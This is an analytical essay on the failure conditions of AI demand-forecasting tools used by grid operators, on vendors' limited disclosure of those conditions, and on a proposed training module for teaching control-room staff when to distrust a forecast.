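Suppose a model gives today's temperature a weight of 70% and yesterday's 30%, and the temperature falls from 5 °C to −11 °C. The model then treats the day as if it were

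$$0.7 \times (-11) + 0.3 \times 5 = -6.2\ \text{°C}$$

If demand follows today's temperature alone and rises by 100 MW for each degree of cold, the forecast is 480 MW too low.

The post also gives the temperature range of one region's data, which before the storm ran from about 12 °F to 86 °F (−11 °C to 30 °C). Itron could not tell in advance whether demand would keep rising below that range or level off once all the heating equipment was running continuously, and it kept rising. Itron adds that the weather forecasts had given days of warning and that "human intervention might be warranted" in such cases.

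A planner would learn much less from Itron's product page, *MetrixIDR System Operations*. The page calls the software the most flexible and accurate on the market and describes an algorithm that continuously tunes forecasts to the latest demand. Just before a cold front, the latest demand reflects milder weather, so this tuning could repeat the mistake PJM's staff made by hand on 23 December 2022.

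Open Climate Fix went further and included a section on known limitations in its *Progress Report*. Its newest model had about half the regional error of its best earlier one, but the national error fell only from 233 MW to 190 MW. The developers found that the model's forecasts were consistently too high or too low in particular weather patterns, which often cover many regions at once, so the regional errors canceled out less than they had expected when added together. If 100 regions each have an error of 5 MW in a random direction, the typical national error is 5 × √100, or 50 MW, but it is 500 MW if all the errors are in the same direction.

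The version in use at the time also performed poorly at night, because its developers had trained it only on forecasts made in daylight. They planned to hide night-time forecasts in the first release and retrain the model later. Open Climate Fix acknowledged that its models received at most two hours of recent history and relied on cloud cover predictions known to be inaccurate.

The companion report describes a gap in the data that operators could plan for. The fast satellite service that supplied the model's images shut down for 48 hours every 26 days and for a month each year, or about 56 days a year. During those periods, Open Climate Fix could use images taken every 15 minutes instead of every five and estimate the missing images. It called the result a close approximation but did not report how much the forecast error would grow.

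The model card discloses much less. It gives the training and validation periods and links to training logs, but lists no limitations. An engineer might find some limitations in the logs, but a planner on shift is unlikely to look there.

The solar service also became more complicated. By 2024, it used one model for the first six hours of the forecast, a blend of two for the next two hours, and the second model alone after that, according to *PV Nowcasting*, a summary by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO). The operating envelope could therefore change partway along a single forecast line on the screen. The project was unusually open, but NESO tells readers of its published report not to rely on any of the contents.

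Some failure conditions follow from what a forecast is designed to show. Yes Energy, another supplier, explains in *Forecasting Energy Demand During Widespread Outages from Extreme Weather* that its Texas forecast shows what demand would be without outages. After a destructive storm, metered demand falls below the forecast because some customers have no power. The difference is an estimate of unserved demand, but an operator who mistook it for forecast error might wrongly lower the next forecast.

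### Assurances without conditions

After the December 2022 storm, a GE spokesperson told S&P Global that grid operators could depend on GE's software for "accurate load forecasts, even in extreme weather events". The statement gives no error figure, temperature or region, so no single bad forecast could prove it wrong, and operators can't use it to tell when to be careful.

The same article shows why the missing detail matters. GE supplied the backup forecast that ERCOT found inadequate in that storm. SPP, which also forecast too little demand, used systems from GE and Enverus as well as its own. The article does not show which system caused the error, so it would be unfair to blame either supplier. But it shows that utilities can buy well-known products and still make large forecast errors in extreme cold.

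Hitachi Energy gives a figure for the accuracy of Nostradamus AI, but uses different baselines in different documents. According to its Japanese announcement (2024), the tool was more than 20% more accurate than one grid company's previous method, in that company's own test. The English announcement (Hitachi Energy, 2024) describes the forecasts as "estimated to be over 20 percent more accurate than some industry targets". The product page compares them with "typical industry metrics".

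A test against one company's old method is evidence about that company, and the result depends heavily on how good the old method was. If the claim means average error falls by a fifth, a 3% error would become 2.4%. At a peak of 60,000 MW, the error would be 1,440 MW instead of 1,800 MW, but the average improvement could come entirely from mild days.

Hitachi Energy's *Autonomous Systems for Energy Transformation* (2026) also promises "transparent reporting" and a user who stays in control. The product page describes transparency as being able to see the process from input data through training to forecast. This could help an engineer investigate a failure, but it does not identify the conditions in which the forecast is poor.

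The size of forecast errors will matter more if control rooms use new tools to run lines closer to their limits, because operators will have less room to correct for them. GE Vernova, which now holds GE's former energy businesses, says its GridOS for Transmission suite helps utilities make decisions faster and operate closer to the system's actual limits. The suite includes forecasting tools.

### Winning weeks and average error

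Enverus supports its accuracy claims with figures from a cold spell in December 2025. On Friday 12 December, it forecast that PJM's demand would peak at about 133,000 MW the following Monday, while PJM forecast 126,000 MW. Actual demand exceeded 135,000 MW. Enverus also reports smaller errors than six grid operators during the cold spell, but its post doesn't include error percentages.

In the week after Winter Storm Fern, PJM's forecasts were too high. Enverus reports an average day-ahead error of 1.83% for 26–30 January 2026, against 3.89% for PJM. Enverus's forecast was higher than PJM's in December and lower in January, and it was closer to actual demand both times. A forecast that was always higher or always lower than PJM's could not have been closer both times.

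These events still do not show how often Enverus does better. A supplier whose forecasts were only as good as the grid operator's would win about ten of twenty notable events by luck, and could publish a post on each. Winning on six grids in the same storm is stronger evidence, but not as strong as winning in six separate storms, because the grids shared much of the weather. Enverus also claims a 25-year record of beating grid operators, but neither post gives yearly figures or mentions an event where the operator's forecast was better.

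Enverus wrote the January post for electricity traders, whose needs differ from an operator's. The post calls the company's lower forecast more "conservative" and the basis for "the best trade". At ERCOT, a conservative forecast is one that usually exceeds actual demand. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG Energy told S&P Global that grid operators typically overestimate demand because this makes more generation available. A vendor can therefore beat an operator's forecast partly by leaving out a margin that the operator wants.

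The standard measure of forecast error treats these two kinds of miss alike. Enverus and most grid operators use the mean absolute percentage error:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|\hat{y}_t - y_t|}{y_t}$$

Here *ŷ* is forecast demand, *y* is actual demand and *n* is the number of hours. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a forecast that is 3% too low counts the same as one that is 3% too high, even though a shortage usually does more harm.

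Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for the Texas and federal energy regulators, called this kind of evaluation "wholly inappropriate". She said that "what matters is not the mean but the misses". She also said the industry had no standards for forecast accuracy and should have them.

Enverus's average error of 1.83% over five days, or 120 hours, could include a large miss. Errors of about 1.76% in 119 hours and 10% in the other would produce the same average. With demand at 136,000 MW, a 10% error would be 13,600 MW. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average does not rule it out. A planner would learn more from the largest error in each direction and the number of hours with errors above 3%, for every cold spell over several winters.

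Amperon, another forecasting company, does count rare events. According to Energy Jobline (2026), its longer-range forecast "captured" 67 of the 68 most extreme demand events on three grids between January 2024 and July 2025, with accuracy above 98%. Since 67 out of 68 is 98.5%, the accuracy figure is probably the same count as a percentage. The strength of the result depends on what counts as a capture and how often the forecast predicted extreme demand that didn't occur, because a tool that predicted extreme demand every day would catch all 68 events.

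Amperon's *AI-Powered Demand Forecasting Platform* describes a feature that may be more useful in a control room. It lets users see how the forecast would change if the weather were, for example, 5 degrees colder or hotter. This helps a planner prepare for errors in the weather forecast, but it can't reveal errors in how the model predicts demand from weather, because the same model calculates demand at the new temperature.

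### Letting a rule choose the days

In its monthly operations report, PJM gives a cause whenever its forecast error at the daily peak exceeds 3%. Because this threshold is fixed, PJM can't choose to discuss only its successes. The January 2026 report by Smith and Kimmel also charts the size and direction of the error at each day's peak, and the average error for each of the past 25 months.

The report also makes it possible to check other people's claims. Its average hourly errors were 4.59% on 27 January and 4.24% on 28 January. If PJM's average for 26–30 January was 3.89%, as Enverus reports, the other three days must have averaged

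$$\frac{5 \times 3.89 - 4.59 - 4.24}{3} \approx 3.5\%$$

Yet none of those three days had a peak error above 3%. The forecast may have been worse away from the peak, or the two companies may have measured different forecasts. PJM's chart uses the forecast from 6 p.m. the day before, while Enverus does not give the time of either forecast. A morning forecast uses older weather information than an evening one, so a fair comparison has to include the time each was issued.

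PJM's rule has gaps too. On 12 January, the peak error was 3.56% but the average hourly error was only 1.74%, so an average would have hidden the peak error. During the December 2022 storm, New England's operator predicted its peak almost exactly but was less accurate in off-peak hours, when Arctic air moved further east than expected. A rule based only on the peak would not have required an explanation of the off-peak errors.

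PJM's explanations are also brief and come after the event. "Temperatures came in much warmer" identifies a likely input error but does not show how many megawatts of forecast error it caused. An engineer would need several years of reports to compile a list of failure conditions from such explanations.

Public weather agencies disclose some limits in advance. The European weather centre, ECMWF, publishes a model card for its AI forecasting system, AIFS, that lists blurred forecasts at longer ranges, tropical cyclones that are too weak, and lower skill in the stratosphere. When the US agency NOAA introduced its AI weather models in December 2025, it said the first version of its main model was worse at predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones.

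A utility still has to work out what these limits mean for electricity. For example, blurring could smooth out a sharp cold front and make the demand forecast change too gradually. *Load Forecasting Initiative*, from EPRI, a research institute that works with utilities, notes that AI weather models also have limited configuration options and cover a limited set of weather variables. It advises system operators to consider validating the models' performance themselves.

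A model card can be unclear about where a model works. NVIDIA's *Earth-2 Checkpoints* (2026) describes a model that predicts sunlight at ground level and lists grid operations among its uses. The card gives the model's use case as the continental United States but its "deployment geography" as global. The second entry presumably describes where people may use the model, but a buyer in another country could mistake it for a claim about where the model works.

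### What rules and guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific requirements. Under Article 13, suppliers of high-risk AI systems must give customers instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The instructions must also explain how people should oversee the system and, where appropriate, describe its input, training and test data. These requirements cover much of what the table above records. But the instructions go to the customer, so the public may never see them.

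The Act's high-risk category includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity, but it does not list individual grid tools. A system that automatically disconnects equipment to prevent damage would probably qualify. An ordinary day-ahead demand forecast probably would not, because its main purpose is scheduling, even though an inaccurate one could contribute to a shortage. A tool that advises operators on switching is harder to classify.

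Suppliers of these high-risk systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Since utilities often keep control-room software for many years, some products may remain exempt long after the rules take effect.

American guidance is mostly voluntary. In its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations to document a system's knowledge limits and how far its results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed it. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries issued joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems. They urged infrastructure owners to demand that suppliers explain how their products use AI, and to keep human oversight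 and a safe way to operate when the AI fails.

NERC's mandatory standards do not directly bind software suppliers. But a buyer can ask a supplier how a forecast's confidence interval changes when the inputs are unlike the training data, a question based on the warning about such intervals in NERC's white paper on machine learning.

### Why suppliers hold back

Suppliers have reasons to keep some information private, such as protecting trade secrets. Even GE's sales brochure carries a proprietary notice forbidding disclosure without written consent. But a supplier can usually describe a failure condition without revealing the model's design. Itron, for example, explained its problem with sudden temperature drops without publishing any code.

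Security is a stronger reason for withholding some details. An attacker who knew that a forecast depended on one weather feed would know to interfere with that feed. The supplier can give such details to the utility in confidence. It has less reason to hide that a forecast is poor in record cold, because an attacker can't control the temperature.

Performance also varies between sites. Hitachi Energy's customers can combine their own data with the company's, so there may be no single training period to publish, and the same software may work well in one region and badly in another. A single accuracy figure could therefore mislead buyers. The supplier could instead publish the range of results across customers and test the product on data from each buyer's coldest days before the sale.

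A supplier that discloses an 8% error in cold snaps may lose customers to a rival that publishes nothing. Utilities can reduce this disadvantage by asking every bidder for the same figures. Suppliers may gain from being open, since Wilden reports that outputs that are uneven or can't be audited are limiting wider use of AI at utilities.

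## How could a training programme teach the envelope?

Grid operators already have to train their control-room staff, so a utility could build on an existing programme. But it would have to assemble most of the teaching material itself, because suppliers publish so little about failure conditions.

### Existing rules and courses

NERC's standard PER-005, *Operations Personnel Training*, requires grid operators to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability, train their staff in those tasks, and review both the list and the training every year. Within six months of adding or changing a task, they must check that each person can do it. Grid operators responsible for certain critical limits must also provide emergency training on a simulator.

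These requirements don't mention AI. The version that FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) approved for the United States is more than a decade old. Still, a utility could treat a new advisory tool as a change to the task of relieving an overloaded line, which would trigger the six-month check.

In the guidelines attached to the standard, NERC recommends defining acceptable performance in measurable or observable terms, such as how quickly or accurately someone must complete a task. The objective "Decides by 11 a.m. whether tomorrow's reserve covers the forecast's likely error, and records the reason" meets this recommendation, whereas "Understands the limits of the demand forecast" does not.

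The simulator requirement is to replicate the behaviour of the grid but not of the operator's software, so an employer could comply by using a simulator whose demand forecasts are always right.

Public material on AI for control-room staff is mostly general. CIGRE wrote its 2024 brochure to inform system operators' staff about machine learning, and Ezekiel Enterprises' *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* is a five-hour distance course for licensed engineers. The training company HSI advises utilities to cover AI in operator training in its *AI in the Control Room*.

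The closest thing to a course on a tool's limits comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory with a simulated control room. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) outlines AI training for people without a technical background. Example topics include how to evaluate a model's performance, data quality and robustness. In a version for a specific tool, trainees study part of the model's training data, sort the cases it classified correctly from those it got wrong, and note how the two groups differ. Fallon gives no results for this training. Utilities may also teach more in-house than outsiders can see.

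### What air traffic controllers learn from one another

Formal courses leave out some knowledge of a tool's limits. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how UK air traffic controllers learn the limits of their tools. They observed work in two operations rooms and training in simulators, and held discussions averaging an hour with 12 controllers and with college instructors.

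The controllers' software warns them when aircraft may come too close together. One controller said that at least half of the possible conflicts it showed were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at weeding out the false ones. Another thought 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" but had learned where to be careful from being caught out.

Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for the boundaries between areas of higher and lower trust. Controllers learn these contours from experience, by watching colleagues, and by asking them why they use a tool the way they do. Different watches (teams on the same shift pattern) use the same tools differently. The study concludes that controllers will need training in the strengths and weaknesses of new AI tools, and that informal sharing is just as important as formal training.

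The study did not test whether the controllers were right about their tools, and a watch could pass on a mistaken rule as easily as a correct one. Controllers also see warnings throughout a shift, whereas each of five grid teams might see only two bad demand forecasts a year. If the teams kept a shared log, each could learn from all ten, and an engineer could check the teams' explanations against the tool's error record.

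### Step 1: Find the failure conditions

The following module is a proposal with invented numbers, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It covers the earlier examples' demand forecast, whose training data contain no temperatures below −5 °C.

An engineer first sorts the errors in the tool's day-ahead demand forecasts by conditions that operators can see, such as the forecast temperature, the type of day and the size of any sudden temperature drop. Suppose the weather service has forecast an evening below −5 °C nine times since the tool came into use. The tool's demand forecast was too low on seven of those evenings, by 800, 520, 430, 350, 240, 150 and 90 MW, and too high on the other two, by 110 and 200 MW. The errors averaged about 320 MW in size, compared with 90 MW on milder evenings.

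Seven low forecasts in nine evenings may not be a pattern, because the true share of low forecasts could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%. That range is too narrow if several of the evenings belong to the same cold spell.

The engineer can learn more by rerunning the model with the actual temperatures. In this example, the response error makes the forecast too low on all nine evenings, by up to 500 MW, while the input error goes in both directions. An operator who learned only that "the forecast runs low in the cold" would be unprepared for an evening milder than the weather forecast, as happened to PJM during Winter Storm Fern.

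Vendor documents can add conditions the utility has not yet experienced. Itron, for example, describes how models lag behind a sudden temperature drop. That lag would justify its own entry, and the engineer could estimate the size of the error by running the model on an artificial cold front.

The utility has no error record for a new tool. HSI recommends connecting a proven model to live systems in read-only or advisory mode. If the utility also logged the tool's errors for a winter before anyone relied on it, the engineer would have errors to sort. The engineer could also run the tool on the coldest days of earlier years, provided those days were not in its training data.

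### Step 2: Write the card

The operator needs the result on a single page, with one row for each condition. The row for severe cold might look like this.

| Condition | Cue on shift | Likely error | Direction | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening colder than the training data | Weather feed gives less than −5 °C for tomorrow's evening peak | About 320 MW on average; 800 MW at worst in nine evenings | Model: too low. Weather input: either way, about 100 MW per degree | By 11 a.m., compare the second forecast and call the forecaster. Add 300 MW of reserve unless both give a reason not to |

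The cue has to be on the operator's screen, so a condition that has no cue there, such as some frozen sensors, doesn't belong on the card. Even a visible cue can fail, because if the feed gives −3 °C for an evening that turns out to be −8 °C, the operator has no reason to use this row. It therefore makes sense to recheck the card whenever a new weather forecast arrives.

The card can't list conditions that no one has discovered. ERCOT's doubled holiday adjustment, for example, would not have been on any card before December 2022. A last row could cover these conditions with a general cue, such as a forecast that differs by more than 300 MW from both the second forecast and actual demand on the most similar past day. The operator would then take the same first steps as in severe cold. This will catch some unknown failures but not those in which all three figures are wrong in the same way.

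A more basic objection is that people can't learn to handle a complex system from a card. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that in fields such as medicine and defence, where mistakes can quickly kill people, trust can't be reduced to simple lists of "dos and don'ts". Wood proposes that people initially approach opaque AI systems much as handlers approach working dogs.

Wood is most concerned with soldiers, who may have seconds to decide and no one to ask. A planner with a day-ahead forecast has hours and can call someone, so a card should be more useful to them. The objection is stronger for switching advice during a fault, when an operator may have no time to read. In both cases, the objection is a good reason to rehearse the card before anyone needs it.

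### What the operator does outside the envelope

Comparing a forecast with a second one takes a few minutes and helps most when the second uses different data or a different method. After Winter Storm Elliott, PJM arranged to run its long-term planning model, which has a longer history and works differently, in parallel with the operations model, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations*. PJM also developed a process to identify and adjust for the risk of forecast error in extreme weather. The summary, dated December 2023, gives no figures for how much these changes improved the forecasts.

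Suppose the main model forecasts 4,900 MW for a −9 °C evening and a second model forecasts 5,300 MW. Averaging the forecasts would hide the 400 MW disagreement, which is the useful information. If the second model's training data include colder winters, the planner has a specific reason to prefer it for this evening. If both models use the same weather feed, even close agreement is no evidence that the feed is correct.

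The planner can call the forecaster to find out what the screen doesn't show. The planner should ask whether newer weather forecasts have changed the expected temperature or the timing of the front, and whether anyone has already adjusted the demand forecast. If the planner doesn't ask the second question, they might each add 300 MW for the same cold evening.

If doubt remains, the planner can raise reserves without changing the forecast. The extra generation covers a forecast that is too low, and leaving the forecast unchanged keeps human corrections out of the tool's error record, which the engineer will need next year. The planner has to decide early enough for the plants to start. A plant that takes 12 hours to start has to be called by 6 a.m. to help meet a 6 p.m. peak.

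After Elliott, PJM also reviewed its triggers for carrying more reserves. In December 2023 it was still developing a trigger for generation lost in extreme temperatures and evaluating risk profiles that would raise day-ahead reserves when demand was uncertain.

The planner can also run a conventional study, which calculates power flows from physics. Running it at 5,400 MW instead of 4,900 MW would show whether any line would overload if demand were that high. When an advisory tool is used on an unfamiliar topology, the operator can fall back on a conventional study. The operator should first confirm the switch positions with field crews, because a study with the wrong topology can make bad advice look safe.

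### Practising with uncertain forecasts

Raising reserves costs money, so the planner also has to judge how likely a shortage must be to justify the expense. IEA Wind, an international research programme, has developed games for practising this kind of decision, and its *Decision making under uncertainty* presents a collection of them for education and discussion.

*How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty* (Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues, 2022) reports on the first game, which 120 people completed. Each played a trader who had to sell either all or half of the expected output of an offshore wind farm. Very strong wind could force the turbines to shut down. The table gives the payoffs.

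| | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Sell all | −5,000 | +5,000 |
| Sell half | 0 | +2,500 |

If *p* is the probability of a shutdown, the two choices have the same average payoff when

$$5{,}000(1-p) - 5{,}000p = 2{,}500(1-p)$$

which gives *p* = 1/3. Above that, a player should sell half.

The game had 20 cases, all from real forecasts. In each, players first saw three forecasts of power output and a single line for wind speed, and made a choice. They then saw the range of outcomes from 75 weather forecasts, drawn as nine percentile lines, and could keep or change their choice. If the 60th-percentile line for wind speed was at the shutdown threshold, 40% of the forecasts were above the threshold, which was enough to favour selling half.

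Players earned more with the percentile lines, and all the highest scores came from decisions made with them. The middle half of the scores also spanned a 33% narrower range. This matters in a control room, where different shifts should respond similarly to the same forecast.

The benefit varied from case to case. In one, the forecast showed little uncertainty, so players expected no shutdown and wrongly took the risk. A demand forecast outside its operating envelope can mislead operators in the same way, because its uncertainty band may be no wider than usual. The simulator exercises should therefore include a forecast with a narrow band that actual demand falls outside.

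The design makes the size of the benefit hard to judge. Players always saw the percentile lines second, so some of the improvement may have come from a second chance to think. But people often don't change their minds enough when they get new information, which would make the lines look less useful than they are. The game was also open to the public, so its players were not necessarily professionals.

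*Behavioural decision-making Experiments in weather-driven Energy Systems* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Giebel, 2022) describes a second game that separates the two kinds of forecast. Players make 20 decisions with each kind, in separate blocks presented in random order, and rate their confidence in each decision from 50% to 100%. After every decision, they see whether a shutdown occurred, what each choice would have earned and their current balance. The presentation gives no results because the game was still open to players.

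A utility could calculate a similar threshold for reserves. Suppose that starting and running an extra 300 MW plant costs $150,000, and that a shortage costs $600,000 in emergency purchases. If the plant would prevent the shortage, starting it is worthwhile when the chance of a shortage exceeds 150,000 ÷ 600,000, or 25%.

With an ordinary reserve of 300 MW, demand would have exceeded the forecast plus the reserve on four of the nine cold evenings, or 44%. An extra 300 MW would have covered the shortfall on three of those four evenings and most of it on the fourth. The card's advice to add 300 MW is therefore reasonable, although with only nine evenings of data, the true chance of a shortfall could plausibly be as low as 14%.

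A planner who follows this advice will start the plant on cold evenings and, more than half the time, not need it. If the trainer doesn't explain this beforehand, the planner may see each unneeded start as a mistake and stop following the advice.

Trainees also need to know the costs of their decisions before they start. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) provides a useful model in its experiment with a simulated grid operator, in which participants decide whether to switch off a circuit in an area of high fire danger when the wind may exceed 50 miles per hour. They first learn how the researchers generated the forecasts, where the uncertainty comes from and how their decisions affect their bonus. If trainees didn't have this information, a trainer couldn't tell whether they had misread the forecast or had a different view of what a shortage costs.

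### Step 3: Teach the reasons briefly

The explanation for this row needs only a few sentences on the mild winters in the training data, the heat pumps' backup heaters and the chance that the weather forecast is wrong.

The trainer can then ask about a case that isn't on the card, such as the windy evening at −3 °C mentioned earlier. Trainees who understand the reason should suspect the backup heaters, but they should also say they would want to check, because the utility has not shown that this happens.

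### Step 4: Rehearse in the simulator

Trainees should practise with a set of perhaps 20 archived forecasts, each shown as it would have appeared on the day, alongside the weather information available at the time. A forecast counts as right if the ordinary reserve would have covered any shortfall, since an error that small would not have changed the decision.

| Type of case | Tool right | Tool wrong |
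|---|---|---|
| Well inside the envelope | 7 | 1 |
| Near the edge, such as −4 °C and −6 °C | 4 | 2 |
| Well outside the envelope | 3 | 3 |

The 14 correct forecasts are there to keep trainees from distrusting the tool in general. If the tool failed in every exercise, trainees would most easily learn to reject it whenever an instructor was watching. Even this set has far more failures than real work, so the trainer should tell trainees how rare failures are on shift.

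The single wrong forecast well inside the envelope tests the last row of the card. The error could come from a software fault like ERCOT's, on a mild day when none of the listed conditions applies. Trainees can catch it only by comparing the forecast with something else.

For the cases outside the envelope, each file must contain evidence that lets trainees tell the three right forecasts from the three wrong ones, such as a second forecast, a weather update or an answer from the forecaster. Without it, the right decision would be to add reserve every time, and the exercise would penalise that sensible precaution whenever the forecast was right.

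Fallon describes a 12-hour PNNL course in critical thinking whose structure would suit these exercises. After a refresher, operators do a simulator exercise without guidance, which measures what they can already do. Lessons, more exercises and debriefs follow, and the course ends with a case for several operators together. The subject is different, but a utility could also use an unguided exercise before the lessons as a baseline to check whether its own module had changed anything.

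### Step 5: Score right and wrong advice separately

Before seeing the tool's forecast, each trainee writes down a demand estimate and a reserve decision. The trainer can then see whether the forecast changed the decision. The scores of three imaginary trainees show why a single total score is not enough.

| Trainee | Right forecasts followed (of 14) | Wrong forecasts rejected (of 6) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
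|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every forecast | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Rejects most forecasts | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Usually tells them apart | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Two of the trainees have the same total but opposite problems. One follows every forecast and needs more practice in recognising failure conditions. The other rejects most forecasts and needs more cases in which the tool is right. Warning this second trainee to be careful would make their performance worse.

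Six wrong forecasts are too few to measure one person's ability precisely. A trainee who rejects five of the six could have a true rejection rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The trainer can use individual scores to decide what to discuss with each trainee, but should judge the module on the combined results, since forty operators would produce 240 decisions about wrong forecasts.

It is also worth recording how trainees reach a decision. Fallon compares the displays an operator opens after an event with an ideal sequence, using two scores:

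$$\text{content} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN} \qquad \text{order} = \frac{L}{K}$$

Here *TP* is the number of ideal steps the operator took, *FP* the number of extra steps and *FN* the number of missing ones. *K* is the number of steps the two sequences share, and *L* is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both.

The ideal sequence for a cold evening might be to check the latest weather, compare the second forecast, call the forecaster and then decide on reserves. Suppose a trainee checks the weather, adds reserve, calls the forecaster and opens an irrelevant alarm display. The two sequences contain five distinct steps and share three, so the content score is 60%. Only two of the three shared steps are in the right order, so the order score is 67%. The trainer can see that the trainee committed to a plant before making a call that might have shown it was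 unnecessary.

A fixed sequence can penalise a good operator who solves the problem another way. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, point out that operators can often relieve a potential overload in more than one way. When they test a neural network that recommends such actions, they therefore score the results, recording how long the operator takes, how much the operator changes on the grid, and how far the equipment remains outside its limits. They also use questionnaires to assess trust and workload, and variation in the operator's heartbeat as a sign of mental effort. The study had only one pilot participant, so it offers a way to measure performance rather than evidence about how operators behave.

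### Training hours and upkeep

The 20 cases would take two hours at six minutes each, and an introduction and debrief might add another hour. A programme could fit this in for one tool but not for every tool and every failure condition, and operators still have to practise blackouts, equipment faults and restoration.

A utility could start with the tool whose errors would do the most harm and teach only the three or four most serious conditions on its card. It could also add some cases to existing exercises. PJM, for example, runs operations drills before summer and winter, and a winter drill could start from a bad demand forecast. Fallon also describes the incentive of offering hours that count towards operators' NERC certification.

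A short refresher each autumn would help with conditions that arise only in winter. Four cases would take under half an hour, and two should be cases where the tool is right.

The card also needs a date and the model's version number. If the utility retrains the forecast on data that include the nine cold evenings, the response error may shrink, and operators using the old card would learn to distrust a tool that has improved. Before retraining, the engineer should keep at least one cold spell out of the training data. The new model's errors on those evenings will give a fairer idea of what to print on the next card.
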